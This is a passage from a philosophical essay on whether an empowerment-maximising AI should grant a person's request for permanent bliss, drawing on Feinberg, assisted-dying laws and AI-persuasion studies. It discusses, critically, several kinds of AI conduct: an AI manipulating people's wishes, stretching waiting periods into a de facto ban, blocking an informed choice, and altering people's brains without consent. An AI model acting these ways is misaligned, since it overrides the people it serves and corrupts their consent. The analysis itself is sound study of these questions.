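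The timing of the wish helps to separate the two problems. Someone who wanted permanent bliss for years before trying it did not get the wish from the trial, although they may know little about the state. If they still want it long after the trial, and for the same reasons, craving is a less likely explanation. If they ask only in the days after a trial, or sometimes beg others to keep them away from the equipment, an AI has good reason to wait.

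### Wishes that come from a poor life

Sen and Nussbaum have long distrusted wishes that people form under deprivation, because people with few opportunities may learn to want only what they can get. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. A lonely person with dull work might similarly decide that friendship and achievement are worthless and that only pleasure counts.

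The gap between De Brigard's prison and Monaco results suggests that people's choices can depend greatly on the alternative. The person in the standard case is healthy but could still be lonely or find life empty, and a wish for permanent bliss may partly be a wish to escape that life.

That does not make the wish involuntary. Schermer argues that patients' goals can still be their own after they have adapted them to an illness, and that to say otherwise would set the standard for autonomy too high. Nearly everyone adjusts their ambitions to their circumstances. She also allows that artificial happiness may sometimes be better than "realistic misery", and asks whether a doctor who insisted on the misery would be acting paternalistically.

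The better response is to improve the person's circumstances and ask again. An AI could help a lonely person find company, or train them for work they might enjoy. If the wish for permanent bliss then disappeared, the AI would have avoided an irreversible mistake. If the wish persisted through years of a much better life, deprivation would no longer explain it well.

Sometimes nobody can improve the person's life, or nobody is willing to try. Refusing them permanent bliss because the wish came from deprivation would then leave them with neither the pleasure nor a better life. Doubt about such a wish is a good reason to delay only while someone is trying to relieve the deprivation.

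### The more irrevocable, the more voluntary

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is perfectly voluntary when the person is competent, knows the relevant facts, and is free from coercion, manipulation and anything that temporarily distorts judgement, such as exhaustion, strong emotion or a drug. Few real choices meet every condition, so Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake.

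His answer is that the more likely, serious and irrevocable the harm a person risks, the more voluntary the choice has to be before others should stand aside. For example, we can let a tired and angry man order a third drink, but we should make sure he is rested and calm before he sells his house. Permanent bliss is completely irrevocable, so the choice has to meet a very strict standard.

The scale can take account of bliss as a possible harm without settling whether it is one, so it does not beg the question against a person who thinks it isn't. Most people would consider the loss enormous, which is a reason to check the request very carefully. Once the request passes the check, the person's own view of the loss decides the matter.

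The check is even more important because the person cannot revoke the choice later. In most medical treatment, a patient who changes their mind can tell the doctors to stop. A person who enters permanent bliss consents once, and nobody can correct a mistake in that consent afterwards. The same is true of kidney donors, yet surgeons accept their consent. The lack of a later veto therefore raises the standard for consent without making it impossible to meet. Someone could still object that no one has the authority to bind their later self so completely, but that objection would apply however freely the person chose.

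Whether any request could pass depends on how strict the standard can get. If it required perfection, every request would fail, because nobody fully understands the causes of their own wishes or knows what bliss is like. Every offer to donate a kidney would fail too. A soft paternalist who kept raising the standard until nobody could meet it would be forbidding the choice because of what it was, which is hard paternalism. One safeguard is to say in advance what evidence would be enough.

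Some people could probably provide very good evidence that they were choosing permanent bliss freely. Suppose a woman of fifty has close friends, interesting work and no history of depression. She has wanted permanent bliss for fifteen years and can state the arguments against it better than most of its opponents. She gives the same reasons whether her life is going well or badly. She still doesn't know what the state is like, but it is hard to see what more anyone could reasonably ask for to show that her choice is voluntary. Many people would think her choice terrible, but that isn't evidence that she didn't make it freely.

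### Did the AI plant the wish?

Fifteen years of reflection would be weaker evidence if an AI had guided it. People who lived alongside a very capable AI would probably discuss a decision of this size with it, and AI systems are already better than people at changing minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than those experts did.

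AI could change what people did as well as what they said. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Its main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

Persuasion seems to be much weaker when an AI has to hide it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study of 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot. After four ordinary weeks, some of them spent eight weeks with a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared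 with 0.36 after a single conversation in which the persuasion was open. The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its arguments.

This is less reassuring for permanent bliss than for politics. Someone considering the procedure will raise the subject themselves, perhaps hundreds of times, so an AI would not have to wait for a chance to influence them. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. People are probably much more attached to their own lives than to those views, and neither experiment tested such an important decision.

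Being persuaded does not by itself make a choice involuntary. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If an AI gives someone a good argument for hedonism and they accept it after trying to refute it, they have chosen as freely as someone who read the argument in a book. If the AI hides the best objections, or keeps raising the subject when they are miserable, their request for permanent bliss is much less clearly their own.

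People may not notice whether an adviser is being honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Researchers had told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and it substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions. People whose AI promoted the theory reported more trust in AI than those whose AI debunked it. Someone's confidence in their adviser is therefore poor evidence that the adviser has been honest.

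The same experiments give some support to delay, because later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. For someone considering permanent bliss, the correction would have to come before the procedure. Costello and colleagues also found that telling an AI to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. That instruction might help less with permanent bliss, since the case for it does not depend on any false claim, and an AI could greatly influence a person by choosing which truths to mention and how often.

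The AI could also talk people out of bliss, since an objective based on empowerment rewards doing so. A decision to stay in ordinary life might therefore be no freer than a decision to leave it. Feinberg's scale still sets a lower standard of voluntariness for staying, because a person who stays can reconsider later.

### When doubt would justify a ban

Feinberg's principle about slave contracts is that it is better to turn away a hundred willing people than to enslave one unwilling person. The same principle can show when doubts about consent would justify forbidding permanent bliss altogether.

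Suppose that 1,000 people ask for permanent bliss, and 900 of them do so knowingly and freely. An inquiry approves 95% of those 900 requests and, by mistake, 5% of the other 100. It therefore approves 855 free requests and 5 that are not free, a ratio of 171 to 1. At that ratio, the inquiry is better than a ban even on Feinberg's principle. But if only 500 of the requests are free, the inquiry approves 475 of them and 25 of the others, a ratio of 19 to 1, and on Feinberg's principle the ban is better. Dworkin would accept two ruined lives to avoid one unjust restriction, so he would prefer the inquiry in both cases.

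A second inquiry could change the result. If it were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 451 of the 500 free requests would pass both inquiries, and only one or two of the others would. With about 360 free requests for every one that was not free, the case for a ban disappears. A delay also helps when the cause of a mistake fades with time, as a craving or a depression often does. Misunderstandings, craving after a trial and wishes that come from a poor life all give an AI reasons to wait and investigate a particular person, but not to refuse everyone permanently.

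Repeating an inquiry achieves nothing if it makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose a single AI had shaped the person's wish, supplied their information and conducted both inquiries. The second inquiry would approve everyone who had passed the first, so the figure would stay at 19. On Feinberg's principle, this could justify a ban until someone outside the AI's influence could examine the requests. It would be strange to have the AI enforce that ban, since its own influence would have made people's consent so hard to trust.

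A ban would also be reasonable if nobody could show that the procedure produced lasting pleasure rather than craving or numbness, because people would be giving up everything else for something they could only guess they would get. Neither ban would assume that permanent bliss is a bad choice, and each would lose its justification once the missing evidence was available. The woman of fifty would have to wait until then, even if her own request was entirely free, because nobody could reliably tell it from one that wasn't.

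## Would waiting periods or a way out remove the conflict?

Assisted-dying laws are the main existing way to handle choices that end all later ones. They let some adults make such a choice, but only after checks that take time and give people chances to change their minds. An AI could handle requests for permanent bliss similarly. It could also offer bliss that people can leave, or a much happier version of ordinary life.

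### How assisted-dying laws use delay

In Oregon, a patient must ask a doctor for a lethal prescription twice, at least 15 days apart, and sign a written request in front of two witnesses. Two doctors must confirm that the patient is able to make the decision and probably has less than six months to live. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor also offers the patient a chance to withdraw when the waiting period ends. Patients who get the prescription decide whether and when to take the drug, and they take it themselves.

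Canada has two sets of rules for assisted dying. If a person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, the *Criminal Code* requires at least 90 clear days between the start of the first assessment and the procedure, unless the person is about to lose the capacity to consent. Two practitioners must also agree that the person has seriously considered other ways to relieve their suffering. If death is foreseeable, there is no longer a minimum wait, according to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which advises doctors on legal matters. Department of Justice Canada describes an earlier rule that gave these patients ten days to reflect. Under both sets of rules, the practitioner must normally offer a last chance to withdraw immediately before the procedure.

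Few people do withdraw. The table draws on Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) and the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Registrar (assisted dying) Annual Report to the Minister of Health* (2026). The Spanish figures are provisional and come from the health ministry, but the campaign group Derecho a Morir Dignamente (2026) published them.

| Place and period | Requests | Withdrawn | Share |
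|---|---|---|---|
| Canada 2024, death foreseeable | 20,399 | 402 | 2.0% |
| Canada 2024, death not foreseeable | 1,233 | 116 | 9.4% |
| New Zealand, year to March 2026 | 1,289 | 42 | 3.3% |
| Spain 2025, completed cases | 1,187 | 91 | 7.7% |

The table leaves out 903 Canadian requests that ended before anyone assessed whether death was foreseeable. When these are included, 3.1% of Canadian requests ended in withdrawal.

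The gap between Canada's two groups doesn't by itself show that a 90-day wait changes people's minds. The groups have different illnesses, and people close to death have less time to withdraw. In that group, 18% of requests ended because the person died of something else first. The reasons for withdrawing suggest that time matters partly because of what people learn and receive during it. In 46% of withdrawals, the person had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and in 28% they had learned more about assisted dying and decided against it. Only 68 people, about 0.4% of those who got that far, withdrew immediately before the procedure.

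Some people seem to want the option more than the outcome. The New Zealand Ministry of Health says that, for some applicants, knowing they have a choice within their control is comfort enough. In Canada, 1,661 people who had requested assisted dying died naturally without choosing a date. Health Canada says this could reflect slow health services, but it also cites research in which approval gave seriously ill people a sense of control. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), which counts prescriptions instead of requests, reports that 5,520 people have received one since 1997 and that 67% of them died from taking the drug. One patient who took it in 2025 had first asked almost seven years earlier.

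Some of the people who ask for permanent bliss might be satisfied with a guarantee that they could have it. An AI that maximised options would have a reason to give them that guarantee, but not to give it to someone who meant to use it.

### Where the comparison fails

None of these laws would apply to the person in the standard case, because that person is healthy. Oregon and New Zealand require a terminal illness likely to cause death within six months. Canada requires patients to have a serious and incurable condition, an advanced decline in capability, and suffering they find intolerable. People who meet these tests give up a future that illness has already shortened or spoiled, whereas a healthy adult who enters permanent bliss might give up fifty good years.

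The illness also makes waiting worse for a dying patient, because a delay can mean more pain, or death before the process ends. This is why Oregon waives the waiting period for patients who are unlikely to survive it, as it did for 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025. A healthy person could wait for years without physical suffering, so a law on permanent bliss could require a much longer wait than any law on assisted dying.

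People who choose assisted dying also want something different from the person in the standard case. Among Oregon patients who died from taking the drug in 2025, 89% had been concerned about losing autonomy, and the same share about being less able to do things that made life enjoyable. They chose death partly because illness was taking away their ability to act. The person in the standard case still has that ability and wants to give it up. Assisted-dying laws therefore show that some societies accept a choice that ends all others, but they are weak evidence that those societies would accept the choice of permanent bliss.

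Some of the safeguards in assisted dying laws would still be useful. In New Zealand, health practitioners may not raise assisted dying with a patient who has not asked about it, and the process stops if anyone suspects that the patient is under pressure. The first rule would stop an AI from suggesting permanent bliss to people who had never considered it, but it would do less once a person had raised the subject.

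### What a waiting period does to the AI's reasons

A wait can catch changes of mind, whereas the confirmations in Heitzig and Potham's proof catch only slips. But it does not give an AI that maximises empowerment a reason to let anyone through. In the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.99, blocking bliss scored 300 bits and leaving it open to a determined person scored 3.17, or about 297 less. Suppose the person must first wait *N* days, with only the eight ordinary options, and then enters bliss. The total is

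300 − 297 × 0.99^*N*

A 15-day wait gives about 45 bits, a 90-day wait gives 180, and a one-year wait gives 292. The total approaches 300 as the wait grows but never reaches it.

The AI would have reason to extend even a very long wait, although it might seem almost indifferent between such a wait and a ban. When the wait ended, it would face the same comparison as on the first day, 3.17 bits against 300. Unless a separate rule stopped the AI from asking the person to wait again, the waiting period would amount to a ban.

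The AI would change its policy only if it expected almost everyone to back out. If people who decline at the final confirmation never ask again, the AI would score higher by offering the choice once more than about 95% of those who reach that step decline. Even in Canada's group with the longer wait, fewer than 10% withdrew at any stage.

Delay is much more useful to people who value a person's choice as well as their options, because it overrides a settled wish only for a time. But if a fifty-year-old expects to live to ninety, a ten-year wait takes away a quarter of the time they could have spent in bliss. The wait should therefore have an end date that everyone knows at the start, and someone other than the AI should decide whether the person has met the conditions. A person who still wants permanent bliss after that is in the same position as the person in the standard case, and someone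 must still either allow the choice or prevent it.

### Waking up to choose again

Nozick's experience machine originally came with a way out. Nozick (1974) imagined that people would select two years of experiences from a large library, then spend "ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank" selecting the next two. During that break, a person could presumably also decide not to go back. In Nozick's 1989 version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people plug in for life.

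Scheduled waking would make bliss temporary, since the person could stop at the next break. Suppose they wake one day in 100, have all nine options that day, and always go back. They have 3.17 bits on each waking day and none on the 99 days between. If V is the sum counted from a waking day, then

V = 3.17 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ V = 3.17 / (1 − 0.366) = 5.0

This is only slightly better than the 3.17 bits for permanent bliss, and far below the 300 bits for blocking. Nozick's two-year interval adds only about 0.002 bits to the score for permanent bliss. Even a person who woke every second day would score 159 bits.

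A more patient AI would not be more lenient, because the person would still have options on only one day in 100. The measure depends mostly on the days when someone can act, and very little on whether they chose how to spend the others. Someone who has decided fifty times to return to bliss therefore scores much the same as someone who decided once and could never reconsider.

### An exit that is always open

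The result changes if the person can leave whenever they like. Suppose leaving takes a day and returns them to ordinary life with the usual nine options. If the AI looks only one day ahead, a person in bliss has two possible outcomes, staying or leaving, which gives them 1 bit. Someone who enters today and never leaves has about 102 bits in total, so the AI still blocks bliss.

Suppose the AI instead looks two days ahead and counts where the person could be at the end. Someone in bliss could leave on the first day and take any of the nine options on the second, so they have 3.17 bits, as many as someone in ordinary life. Their total is 317 bits, even if they never leave. Blocking bliss scores 300, so the objection disappears, and the AI has a small reason to make bliss available. Looking further ahead strengthened the case against permanent bliss, but it helps here, as it did for the helper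 that stopped guarding the corridor.

An exit can remove the conflict only if the AI uses the original measure of empowerment. The effective empowerment of Myers and colleagues doesn't count actions that a person never takes. Someone who stayed in bliss for good would score 0 bits a day with or without an exit, so an AI that maximised effective empowerment would still try to keep them out.

For an exit to remove the conflict, the person must also be able to return to nearly all of their ordinary options. They may lose friends and skills while in bliss. If they could return to only seven of their eight ordinary options, their total would be 300.2 bits, just above the figure for blocking. If they could return to only six, it would be 281 bits, and the AI would block bliss again. To avoid this, the AI would have to look after the person's body, money and home, and perhaps retrain them when they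 came out.

An exit that no one in bliss could ever want to use may be an option in name only.

Canadian law suggests one way to make leaving easier. A person whose death is foreseeable can agree in writing to assisted dying on a particular date, even if they lose the capacity to consent before then. If they later refuse or resist through words, sounds or gestures, the practitioner can no longer rely on the agreement, although involuntary reactions to touch do not count. The equipment for bliss could likewise switch off at any sign of reluctance, without waiting for a reasoned request. But a person who gave no sign might be content or might be unable to give one, and the only way to find out would be to interrupt the bliss.

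### Is compulsory waking an imposition?

Some people dislike the idea of waking even when it is part of the offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, among the students in Weijers's 2014 study who refused Nozick's original machine, 9% gave a reason such as "getting out every two years would be depressing". That is only about six people, and they were considering a simulated life. But leaving the most intense pleasure possible could be much worse than leaving a pleasant simulation.

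If the person agrees beforehand to be woken periodically, waking them seems no more paternalistic than a surgeon bringing a patient round from an anaesthetic on schedule. But the person in the standard case asked for permanent bliss, and if the AI is the only provider, they may accept the wakings just because the alternative is no bliss at all. Someone who mainly wanted pleasure would lose about 1% of it by waking one day in 100, but a person who wanted to be finished with decisions would have to make the largest decision of their life again every few months.

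Waking people on a schedule only postpones the decision about whether to allow permanent bliss. The first waking has a good justification, because until then nobody in bliss has been able to compare it with ordinary life, and nobody can ask them whether they want to be awake without waking them. Soft paternalists could accept one interruption for that reason, and probably several. But once the person has come out, thought about it and asked the AI not to wake them again, the AI has to choose. It can agree, which allows permanent bliss after a trial, or it can keep waking them every 100 days for the rest of their life, which overrides an informed choice for the person's own good.

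A ten-hour waking may also be too short if bliss leaves a craving behind, because the person would be deciding when the craving was strongest. A month awake in every two years would give the craving more time to fade, and would reduce the person's time in bliss by about 4%. But the longer the AI keeps them awake against their wishes, the more the safeguard resembles the prevention it was meant to replace.

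### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce wants to make people far happier without taking them out of ordinary life. As a teenager, he learned that stimulating the brain's reward system produces no tolerance, and thought that everyone could be happy all the time. In an interview with What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?, he recalls being disappointed that nobody shared his enthusiasm for "perpetual wirehead bliss". He concluded that any workable plan would have to preserve what he calls information-sensitivity, meaning that people's feelings still respond to what happens around them.

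Pearce's answer is a range of pleasant states instead of a single maximum. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on his website, HedWeb, he proposes using gene editing and AI to replace pain with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would have better and worse moments, but none below the neutral point between pleasure and suffering. The EA Forum entry *David Pearce* contrasts this with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss" and notes that he considers it compatible with many different values.

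Suppose a person's mood now runs from −10 to 10, and the change moves it to between 50 and 70. Finishing a good piece of work might raise it from 60 to 68, and touching a hot stove might lower it to 50. The burn would still feel better than the best moment of their old life, but worse than the moment before it, so they would have a reason to move their hand. In permanent bliss, nothing the person did could make them feel better or worse, so they would have no such reason to do anything.

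This would be close to ideal for an option-preserving AI. The person keeps eight ordinary options a day and the motivation to use them, and might gain options if depression or anxiety had been holding them back. But nobody has yet made such a change to a human being, and it is unclear whether a drop from wonderful to very pleasant would make people avoid danger as reliably as pain does. A wider range of moods would probably motivate them better, but they would spend more time well below the maximum.

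A person who wants bliss only for the pleasure might accept a life on Pearce's gradients instead. If an ordinary day is worth 1 unit of pleasure to them and a day of permanent bliss is worth 10, a life on the gradients that averaged 9 would provide most of the gain and keep every option open. A strict hedonist could still insist on permanent bliss for the extra unit. But a person's response to the offer would at least show how much of their request was about pleasure and how much was about leaving ordinary life behind.

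Pearce's plan would not satisfy someone who wants to stop choosing. She would still face the same decisions each morning, and her feelings would still push her towards some options and away from others, because that is what the gradients are for. The decisions might become more enjoyable, which would be enough for someone who found them exhausting only because they made her anxious, but not for someone who thinks she has done enough deciding for one lifetime and wants it to end.

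An AI that maximised empowerment would also have a reason to alter people's brains without asking, so that they stop wanting permanent bliss, since it scores highest when people could enter bliss but no longer want to. But someone who has asked for permanent bliss has not agreed to that change.
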